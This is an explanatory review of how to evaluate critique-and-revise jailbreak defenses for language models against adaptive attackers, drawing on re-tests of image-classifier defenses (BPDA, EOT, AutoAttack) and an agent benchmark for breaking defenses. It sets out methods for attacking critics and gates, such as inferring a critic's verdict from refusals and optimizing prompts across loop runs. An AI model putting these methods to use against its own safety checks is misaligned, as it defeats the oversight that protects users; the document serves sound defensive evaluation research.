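# Evaluating critique-and-revise defenses against attackers who know how they work

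## Critique-and-revise defenses and what an attacker may know about them

Companies that offer language models to the public usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. This training sometimes fails, so some operators add an inference-time defense, which works while the model is answering and leaves its weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. One such defense is the critique-and-revise loop, in which a model drafts an answer, a critic checks the draft for harmful content, and a model rewrites the draft before the user receives anything. Testing the loop means attacking it, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the loop and how hard the attacker tries.

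A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce output its developer tried to prevent. The user is the attacker and usually wants the text itself. A prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the outsider's instructions. The user is the likely victim, since the planted text may make an assistant send out private data or delete files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the field this way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include a user's own attempt to override an application's instructions, and reserves "indirect" for the planted kind.

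Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, favor working at inference time because safety training takes too many resources to repeat for every new jailbreak and tends to make the model less helpful to ordinary users. A prompt is much quicker to change, and an operator can add one to an open model that somebody else trained with little attention to safety. NIST also cites defense in depth, an ordinary security practice, since a check on the output may catch what training missed. But it warns that a model-based check can itself be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model it checks. *REFLECTOR* (2026), which trains step-by-step reflection into the model, objects that a safety instruction in a prompt stays outside the model's trained behavior, and that the model can ignore it or follow it only superficially.

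### The loop as three draws

Write x' for a prompt after the attacker has worked on it, and p(y | x') for the probability that a model produces the text y when given x'. Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, writes the loop as three samples, where "~" means "drawn from":

```
draft:     y_o ~ p(y | x')
critique:  y_c ~ p(y | x', y_o)
revision:  y_r ~ p(y | x', y_o, y_c)
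```

Each line also has its own instruction, which the notation omits. Gallego asks the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer using that critique. The user receives only the revised answer, y_r. The three roles are the generator, the critic and the reviser, and one model can fill all of them.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with an email asking a colleague for data. The draft y_o is "Send me the data ASAP". The critique y_c points out that this may come across as impolite. The revision y_r makes the same request more politely: "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" The critique supplied all the new information and the reviser had to act on it, so the process can go wrong at either step.

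x' appears to the right of the bar in all three lines, which matters for security because the generator, the critic and the reviser all receive the attacker's text. An attacker who knows about the critic and the reviser can therefore write for them too. An attacker who doesn't know about them may still succeed by luck. Kim and colleagues found that most failures of their loop arose in the revision, where the model had a correct critique and still followed the jailbreak.

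The loop is also random. The chance of a given final answer is an average over every draft and critique that might have come before it,

```
p(y_r | x') = Σ p(y_r | x', y_o, y_c) · p(y_c | x', y_o) · p(y_o | x')
```

with the sum running over all y_o and y_c. One run of the loop is one sample from this distribution. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer through 2% of the time. An attacker who submits it 50 times, with independent draws, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. So "the attack fails" is an incomplete statement until somebody says how many tries the attacker had.

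### From better drafts to a defense

Critique and revision entered AI safety as a way of making training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to elicit harmful responses. They had the model criticize its own response under a principle drawn at random from a short list, rewrite the response, and repeat the process with another principle. In their worked example, the user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an invented app. The critique objects that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and the revision advises against it. Further rounds made the responses progressively less harmful, and writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. The team then fine-tuned the model on the final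 revisions and trained it further with reinforcement learning. No critic runs when a user talks to the finished model, so constitutional AI is not an inference-time defense, though people sometimes discuss the two together.

Madaan and colleagues moved the loop to inference time and used it to improve the quality of answers. With one model, three prompts and no training, they got an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. The gain on mathematical reasoning was at most 0.2 points because the model mostly could not detect its errors. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was incorrect, the gain rose above 5 points. This limitation matters for defense because a loop can repair only what its critic detects, and a jailbreak is partly an attempt to make a harmful answer look appropriate.

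Some designers therefore force the critic to find fault. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which uses the loop to reduce factual errors in industrial settings, requires exactly three flaws per draft so that the critic cannot report none. Kim and colleagues, who adopted the self-refinement loop as a jailbreak defense, begin the critic's reply with a phrase that presupposes a problem. Forcing the critic to find fault makes sense when the draft is harmful, but it encourages the critic to invent a problem when the draft is harmless, which is one reason to put a filter before the loop.

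A simpler version of the loop leaves out the revision. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) pass the response to another instance of a language model and ask it whether the response is harmful. Critics have since appeared in products. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes one for Google's browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. The critic, a separate model, checks each proposed action against the user's goal, vetoes those that do not fit, and sends feedback so that the planning model can try again.

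### What designers can vary

With a gate, meaning the rule or classifier that decides whether a draft is fit to release, and a limit of T rounds, the loop looks like this:

```
y_0 ~ p(y | x')
for t = 0, 1, ..., T−1:
    if the gate passes y_t: release y_t and stop
    c_t     ~ p(c | x', y_t)
    y_(t+1) ~ p(y | x', y_0, c_0, ..., y_t, c_t)
if the gate passes y_T: release it; otherwise use the fallback
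```

Almost every line hides a decision that matters to an attacker.

Self-Refine uses one model to generate, critique and revise. This is easy to set up, but an input that misleads the model as generator may well mislead it as critic too. Gallego also tried a separate critic specialized in judging text. To avoid switching between two models, he then merged the generator and critic into one by averaging their weights.

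Defenses also differ in what the critic reads. In the three-line version, it reads both the prompt and the draft. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares three arrangements for a critic that only labels text as harmful or not. Reading just the prompt takes the least computation, since a flagged prompt never reaches the generator. Reading just the draft keeps the user's words away from the critic. Reading both gives the critic the most context but takes the most computation. Chrome's critic is more restricted. It receives only metadata about the proposed action and no raw web content, so, as Parker puts it, nothing on the web can poison it directly. An attacker still has an indirect route, because the proposal comes from a planner that has read the web page, just as a draft comes from a generator that has read x'. Narrowing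 what the critic reads makes that route longer and probably harder.

Gallego's loop has no gate and revises every answer, harmful or not. Kim and colleagues use a cost model, trained separately to score harm, and revise a draft only when its score is positive. *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (2025) has the model estimate the probability that its own answer is harmful and compares the estimate with a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful drafts but also more harmless ones. Any defense can reach perfect safety by refusing every request, but this causes over-refusal, the harm done to ordinary users when a defense refuses innocent requests or spoils the answers to them.

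Each round makes the defense slower and more expensive because it adds two model calls, a critique and a rewrite, on top of whatever the gate needs. Even a single rewriting pass adds a noticeable delay. *D-Judge* (2026), an output-rewriting defense, reports an extra 5.4 milliseconds per generated token (a word or part of a word), or 2.7 seconds for a 500-token answer. Self-Refine stops after at most four rounds, and Kim and colleagues, who went to ten, found little improvement after the fourth.

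Papers tend to give little detail on the fallback, which is what the defense does when the last allowed revision still fails. Self-Refine returns the last draft. That is fine for emails, but in a defense it lets an attacker succeed by keeping the revisions harmful for T rounds. Refusing is safer but adds to over-refusal. Chrome's planner can hand control back to the user after repeated failures, which makes sense against prompt injection, where the user is on the defender's side, but not against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

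### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attack is a fixed set of prompts collected before the defense existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed for, or optimized against, the defense being tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which studies defenses for image classifiers, the attacker starts after the defense is completely specified and can use that knowledge freely within the agreed rules, called the threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

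An attack can use heavy computation without being adaptive. Brown and colleagues ran an optimizer for many steps to find a string of characters that breaks the generator, then tried the string on the generator and critic together. This attack was adaptive against the generator alone but static against the pair, because the search did not account for the critic. Nasr and colleagues complain that much testing of language-model defenses stops at about this level, with generic algorithms that nobody has adjusted to the defense.

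How an attacker can adapt depends on access. A white-box attacker knows the design and has the weights and internal values of every component. In a critique-and-revise loop, this includes the hidden drafts and critiques, and the attacker can calculate how a small change in the prompt would shift the gate's score. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a version in which the system also returns its output probabilities, which give an automated search much more information than text alone. A gray-box attacker knows the design and perhaps the critic's instructions but has only some of the components, for example when the generator is open-weight and the critic is private. Definitions vary slightly, and NIST includes knowledge of the defense in its white-box category. Stating knowledge and access separately is better, since someone who has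 read the paper describing a loop may still be able to attack it only through a chat window. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, following Kerckhoffs' principle.

Brown and colleagues point out that even with black-box access, an attacker can infer the critic's verdict when a flagged answer turns into a refusal, and so search for inputs that pass. The query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may submit, limits this search. *D-Judge* tries to disrupt the search by rewriting answers so that their meaning stays the same but the attacker's automatic scorer gives a misleading measure of progress. Its stated limitation is that it is unlikely to work against attackers who perfect their prompts on another model beforehand.

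### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempted harmful goals that the attacker achieves, under a stated judge and number of attempts. The judge is the person or model outside the defense that decides whether an attack worked. The choice of judge can affect the ASR more than any other factor. After one round of Kim and colleagues' loop on the model Zephyr, the ASR was 5.3% according to a harm-scoring model, but 70.9% when responses without refusal phrases were counted as successes. The choice matters especially for revision loops, since a good revision may answer safely without refusing.

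Suppose the judge is right. Let f(a, g) be 1 if the defense holds when the attacker uses attack a in pursuit of goal g, and 0 if it fails. For a set of attacks A, measured robustness is

```
R(A) = mean over goals g of [ min over attacks a in A of f(a, g) ]
```

and the ASR is 1 − R(A). The minimum is there because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If two attacks each achieve 30 goals out of 100 and the goals do not overlap, the ASR is 60%, although neither attack exceeds 30% alone. Now add an attack to A. The minimum for each goal either stays where it was or drops from 1 to 0, so R(A) can fall and can never rise. True robustness on those goals is R over every attack that the threat model allows, and no tester has tried them all. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound.

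How informative the bound is depends entirely on the attacks used. A static set of attacks that never succeeds yields R ≤ 1, which holds for any defense. Testing more ordinary inputs does little to expose rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion, whereas an attacker searches for that one case. A high ASR shows that the defense fails under the threat model tested. A low ASR is evidence of robustness if the attacker was capable, knew the defense and tried hard, but it is not proof. Nasr and colleagues say that the most testing can do is fail to prove the defense broken.

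The argument holds only under certain conditions. The judge must not count so many harmless answers as successful attacks that the estimate falls below the true robustness, because the estimate is then no longer a valid bound. The attacks must stay within the threat model, and the defense must stay the same. If its designers rewrite the critic's instructions after a bad result, the old prompts become a static attack on a new system, and the adaptive attacker has to start again.

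## Re-tests of image-classifier defenses

Most of what researchers know about testing a defense against an informed attacker comes from work on image classifiers. In 2017, 2018 and 2020, researchers attacked published defenses with full knowledge of how they worked and compared the results with those originally reported. The defenses' authors greatly improved their own testing over those years, but researchers still broke most of the defenses they re-tested.

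An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an image x, and y for the correct label. Then x' is an adversarial example made from x if

```
C(x') ≠ y   and   ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε
```

The bound ε keeps the change so small that a person would still label the image y. Testers often measure the change by the largest shift in any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255 of the full range, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. It is the R(A) defined earlier, with images in place of goals.

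To find x', most attackers follow the gradient. A network's loss L(x, y) measures how wrong its output for x is when the right answer is y, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to nudge the pixels so that the loss rises fastest. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that nudge many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack one can build from gradients alone. From a random starting point within the bound, each step is

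```
x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )
```

where α is the step size and Proj pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The attacker is climbing the loss, despite the name.)

### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 several groups had stopped trying to label altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Such a detector is the closest equivalent in image classification to a critic that only passes or blocks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) collected ten detectors from seven papers and considered three attackers. The first did not know that a detector existed. The second knew the detector's design and all its parameters. The third knew the design and the training method but had to train a copy on other data, hoping that images that fooled the copy would also fool the original.

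Even the attacker who knew nothing about the detector did well, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger search than many of the original papers had. Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their authors believed. One of them, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger search it caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of untouched images. The fully informed attacker beat all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

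To fool classifier and detector at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". Let Z_F(x)_i be the classifier's score for class i, out of N classes, and Z_D(x) the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image:

```
G(x)_i     = Z_F(x)_i                         for i ≤ N
G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j
```

When the detector flags an image, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the extra class gets the top score. Otherwise an ordinary class does. Making G choose a wrong ordinary class therefore also requires evading the detector, and an existing attack algorithm can do both. One detector had caught 98% of the uninformed attacker's images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack on G succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion than an attack on the undefended classifier. An attacker working from a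 copy succeeded 98% of the time against a very similar detector.

The least effective detectors used another neural network, or extra network layers, to judge the image. This is discouraging for a loop in which one language model checks another, though it is only an analogy. A different detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, where border pixels are nearly always zero. It was detecting the changes that the usual attacks make to those pixels. On CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared.

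One detector was harder to beat. It ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. An attack using a merged function like G failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped at this first adaptive attack, they would have reported a fairly good defense. Instead, they looked for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and this worked 98% of the time. The second attack needed about five times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10, although a person still could not see the change. They called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

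Seven of the ten detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. Some of the gap between their figures and the originals could come from the rebuilding. The later re-tests mostly avoid this problem.

### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

Authors then began running iterative attacks such as PGD on their own defenses, and many defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design gave gradient attacks no useful direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed. Using better gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

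A defense can obfuscate gradients by including a step that has no derivative, such as rounding. It can also do so by drawing random numbers, so that the gradient for one draw is misleading for the next. A third way is to run networks repeatedly, each on the previous one's output, until the gradient vanishes or explodes. A critique-and-revise loop does all three because it samples discrete text at random and feeds it back in.

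Certain results show that an attack is faulty. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is faulty. An attack is also faulty if random guessing beats it, or if it still fails when the tester removes the limit on distortion. Without that limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture, so the success rate should reach 100%.

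For steps without a derivative, the remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose the defense cleans each image with a function g before classifying it. Since g is supposed to return nearly the same image, g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

```
∇_x L(g(x), y)  ≈  ∇_u L(u, y)   evaluated at u = g(x)
```

The attacker still runs the real g on the forward pass and ignores it only when computing the gradient. If g changes its input a lot, the attacker can replace it on the backward pass with any smooth function that stays close to g.

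Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. The original paper reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed for the encoding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the encoding's step function with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. The original paper also reported 80% for a version trained on adversarial examples. That fell to 30% in the re-test because the model had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training. The same kind of training achieves roughly 50% without the encoding.

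For random defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws r_1, ..., r_n of the defense's randomness, a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT:

```
∇_x E_r[ L_r(x, y) ]  ≈  (1/n) · Σ ∇_x L_(r_i)(x, y)
```

One defense resized and padded each image at random. The paper proposing it reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0%, even though the re-test counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

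Another defense, PixelDefend, used a generative model to make each image more probable before classifying it, which is a little like revising a suspicious draft. The paper argued that an end-to-end attack was unlikely to succeed because gradients would vanish over such a long computation. BPDA avoided backpropagating through that computation and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks, 2020

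Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defense papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from the leading conferences and circumvented every one without inventing any new technique. The original tests fell short because researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own.

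"Circumvented" covers a wide range of outcomes, as five of the CIFAR-10 results show.

| Defense | Idea | Robust accuracy its authors reported | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest activations in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several models to disagree in their errors | 48% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Let many classifiers vote on a binary code | 57% | under 5% |
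| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Use one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images and average | about 57% | 43.9% |

(The ensemble figures are for a smaller distortion limit, 0.01.) Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. The individual results look solid, because the researchers had code from the defenses' authors in every case, and twelve of the thirteen groups replied and confirmed the findings.

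A recurring lesson from the thirteen defenses is that an attack should target the whole defense. "Mixup Inference" ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, though each run had failed on its own. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending step, and accuracy fell nearly to 42.5%, the same classifier's accuracy without blending. The adaptive attack in the original paper had done little better than one that ignored the defense, and an adaptive attack that adds so little is probably a poor one.

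Complicated defenses often depend on one or two parts. One classifier built on generative models combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector, and standard attacks failed against it. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Attacking only that term with PGD reduced accuracy to below 5%. They also found that the MNIST version mislabeled unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time because of its random sampling, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly.

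The attacker also needs a loss that tracks success. In asymmetrical adversarial training, the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every detector's score equally does this without changing the answer. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time, and rewarded only its lead over the other classes, lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

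Tramèr and colleagues' top lesson is to keep the attack simple, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. Breaking the ensemble took little ingenuity. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%. Repeated runs and a second, quite different attack finished breaking the defense.

They warn against turning any of this into a template, because for any fixed attack, someone can design a weak defense that happens to stop it.

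### One case from hypothesis to result

The detector in a paper called *The Odds Are Odd* works while the classifier is running. Its authors assumed that adversarial examples are fragile, so that a little random noise should change the classifier's scores much more for an altered image than for an ordinary one. Write z(x)_i for the score of class i and y for the class the classifier has predicted. For every other class i, the detector adds random noise δ to the image many times and computes the average

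```
E_δ[ z(x+δ)_i − z(x+δ)_y ]  +  [ z(x)_y − z(x)_i ]
          s1                          s2
```

The detector rejects an image if s1 + s2 exceeds a threshold for any class. The authors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 within the usual limit. They had also tried an adaptive attack that used PGD with EOT to make the images withstand noise, but it had little success.

Tramèr and colleagues found nothing obviously wrong in the paper, so they examined the two terms separately. s1 is large when noise easily flips the prediction, and s2 is large when the classifier is very confident. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop right beside the boundary between two classes, where noise easily flips the prediction, so their s1 is large. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which produces abnormal confidence and therefore an abnormal s2. Adding EOT lowers s1 but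 leaves s2 as abnormal as before. Every attack tried in the paper therefore stood out on either s1 or s2.

The hypothesis was that an image with ordinary values of both would pass. To get one, they took an untouched image x_t from a different class and altered x until its scores matched, minimizing

```
‖ z(x') − z(x_t) ‖²
```

This fooled the classifier every time, but the detector caught 17% of the images. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise, and more compute, caught 10%. They then applied EOT to the new objective so that the scores would also match under noise. The detector caught none of the resulting images, though it rejects some ordinary images by mistake.

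The defense's original evaluation used a suitable attack method but optimized the wrong objective. In 2019, a separate team found nearly the same attack as Tramèr and colleagues, who add that matching scores is much harder when the underlying classifier is adversarially trained. The detector might therefore work better with such a classifier, but they left that question open.

### What survived, and the standard tests that followed

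Adversarial training is the main idea that the re-tests did not overturn. Mądry and colleagues choose the network's weights θ by solving

```
min over θ of  E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Each training step runs PGD against the current network and trains on the images it finds, so the attack adapts as the network changes. The paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2018 re-test could not undermine the result and measured 47%. This protection is still modest, since an undefended network gets about 95% on clean images, and it mainly covers the kind of distortion used in training.

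Once researchers had a few dependable results to compare against, they could build a standard test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Three use gradients and one only queries the model. The tester has nothing to tune, and poor tuning is a common reason that attacks are accidentally weak. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got lower accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defenses with handmade attacks, which succeeded completely on two that AutoAttack only partly broke.

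*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack that also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model. For the leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58% and the lowest known accuracy was 66.56%. That gap is impressively small, given how far accuracy fell in the earlier re-tests. The benchmark is still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on its main leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's current standard tool. Even a shortened version of AutoAttack seems to give similar numbers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test images because computing power was limited, and its accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

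RobustBench achieves this reliability partly by leaving out the hard cases. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, have random components, or run an optimization loop on each input, because no standard attack works well across them. Those are the image defenses that most resemble a critique-and-revise loop. A separate re-test of nine defenses that optimize at inference had to attack each one individually.

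*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that the test is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the default distortion limit. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, and the 2017 re-test showed that catching an attacker who isn't trying to hide means little.

### Can language models do the re-testing?

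Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for a particular defense. A language model is a different kind of automated tool, because it can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. In 2023, Carlini broke a defense called AI-Guardian with a language model's help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model could do such work on its own. By then, they note, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed image defenses to be ineffective.

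The benchmark by Carlini and colleagues has 51 implementations of published defenses, as researchers released them, and 24 that Google had rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyze. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the distortion limit. Carlini and colleagues count a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images. General-purpose coding agents broke none, so they built a specialized agent that works in four stages: running the defense, obtaining a usable gradient, taking one step along it, and iterating.

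With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 published defenses running, found gradients for 22, got a single-step attack to work on 13 and broke 11, or 21%. It also broke 13 of the 24 course versions. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the course versions, 18, but only about 13% of the published defenses. The agent spent much of its effort on outdated software, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow. When an attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never worked out the fix, although human attackers had solved this problem in 2018. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

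In early 2025, a model could break some published defenses without guidance once people had split the job into stages. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. An attempt costs only a few dollars, so even a mediocre automatic attacker is worth running before publishing a defense. If the attacker fails, that is only weak evidence that the defense works, because people had already broken some of the defenses that the 2025 model could not.

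### What changes when the input is text

An image attacker has to stay within ε of a real photograph, so the correct label is known in advance and a program can check whether the attack worked. Someone trying to jailbreak a language model can write anything, at any length, and a judge, who can be wrong, has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Testers also lose a useful check on their attacks. With images, they can raise ε, and if the success rate doesn't eventually reach 100%, the attack has a fault. The closest substitute for text is probably to allow more attempts, but the success rate isn't guaranteed to reach 100%.

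Text is also discrete. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, but there are no words partway between "cat" and "dog". A PGD step therefore usually lands between words, and the attacker has to substitute a nearby word that may not work. In a critique-and-revise loop, the draft and the critique are also sampled text, and each sampling step breaks the gradient. One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 re-test came closer to language. It protected a speech recognizer by checking that the transcript of part of a recording agreed with the transcript of the whole. Tramèr and colleagues beat it every time with barely more distortion than an unprotected recognizer required, but they were adjusting a sound wave, which can be changed by tiny amounts, as an image can.

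The ideas behind the two gradient remedies apply to critique-and-revise loops better than the formulas do. A tester can search for prompts that succeed across many runs of the loop, as EOT does with inputs to random classifiers, and can replace a component that is hard to search through with an easier approximation.

Nobody has an attack for text with the standing of PGD or AutoAttack, one that has lowered the reported figures for dozens of defenses and then stopped finding much more. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues described jailbreak research as young compared with the decade of work and hundreds of papers on images. A reader can be fairly sure that a defense scoring 66% on RobustBench has a true figure close to that, but can't yet be as sure about a 5% attack success rate reported against a language-model defense.

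## Re-tests of image defenses that optimize while they run

RobustBench leaves out defenses that optimize while they run. Like a critique-and-revise loop, these defenses examine an input, change something and repeat before they answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and adding the defense never helped when the underlying classifier was already robust.

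### How the nine defenses work

Seven of the nine use input purification, which changes the image before the classifier sees it. AID-purifier, for instance, has a second network S that estimates the probability that somebody has tampered with an image. Given a suspect image x', the defense looks for a small correction δ that makes this estimate as low as possible:

```
δ*    ≈ argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_d of S(x' + δ)
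label = C(x' + δ*)
```

C is the classifier, and ε_d limits how much the defense may change the image. The defense finds the correction in ten gradient steps, much as a critique-and-revise loop might revise a draft until the gate's score falls. The other two defenses use model adaptation, which adjusts the classifier's internal values for each input and leaves the image unchanged.

Croce and colleagues also list the components used in the nine defenses. All nine iterate, and those that use gradient descent take between one and 40 steps. Seven rely on an auxiliary network, much as a critique-and-revise loop may rely on a separate critic. Three involve randomness, and one compares the input with outside images.

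The attacker in the re-test has white-box access to everything except the random numbers that the defense will draw.

### What the re-test found

The table gives seven of the nine results, all on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. "Model alone" is the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defense.

| Defense | What it does to each input | Reported | Re-tested | Model alone | Slowdown |
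|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive denoising purification | Adds noise, removes it with a generative model, averages ten runs | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | Changes the image until the classifier treats two altered copies alike | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Anti-adversary | Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
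| SODEF | Passes the features through a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD | Attacks the image again, away from every class at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | Restores structure that natural images share | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a tampering score | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |

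Adaptive denoising purification lost more than half its reported accuracy in the re-test, but it did protect an otherwise undefended classifier. However, an adversarially trained network does better with a tiny fraction of the computation at run time.

The model's measured accuracy was lower with each of the last four defenses in the table than without it, by 1.7, 2.0, 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so only AID-purifier's drop is large enough to treat as real. It is safer to conclude that the other three did nothing useful. HD, for example, left a second classifier's accuracy at 59.2% and raised a third's from 45.0% to 45.2%.

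A correction can do harm because it also acts on images that the classifier would have got right. HD can push such an image over the boundary into another class, especially if the attacker has already moved it close to that boundary.

The anti-adversary defense could not have worked even in principle. It makes the classifier more confident in whatever label it has already chosen, so a wrong answer stays wrong. It does disrupt attacks that follow the confidence scores, but when Croce and colleagues used an attack that sees only the final label, with 10,000 queries per image, the result was 66.6% with and without the defense.

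### Why iteration misled the original testers

Because gradients can vanish or explode over many optimization steps, testers often used BPDA and treated the purification as if it returned its input unchanged. This approximation becomes less accurate as the number of steps grows. For self-supervised purification, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the intermediate images as well as the last one, which pushed the whole sequence toward a wrong label. Accuracy was 3.7% after 1,000 iterations of this attack. In the original evaluation, a one-step attack often beat a many-step one, which was a warning sign.

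One defense adds corrections to a network's inner layers. Its designers didn't try an adaptive attack, arguing that it was infeasible, partly because the gradient was too hard to compute. The re-test ran the defense to completion, treated its corrections as constants and took the gradient of the final pass only. On a rebuilt version of the defense, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, this crude approximation cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%. A better optimizer then cut it to 5.6%.

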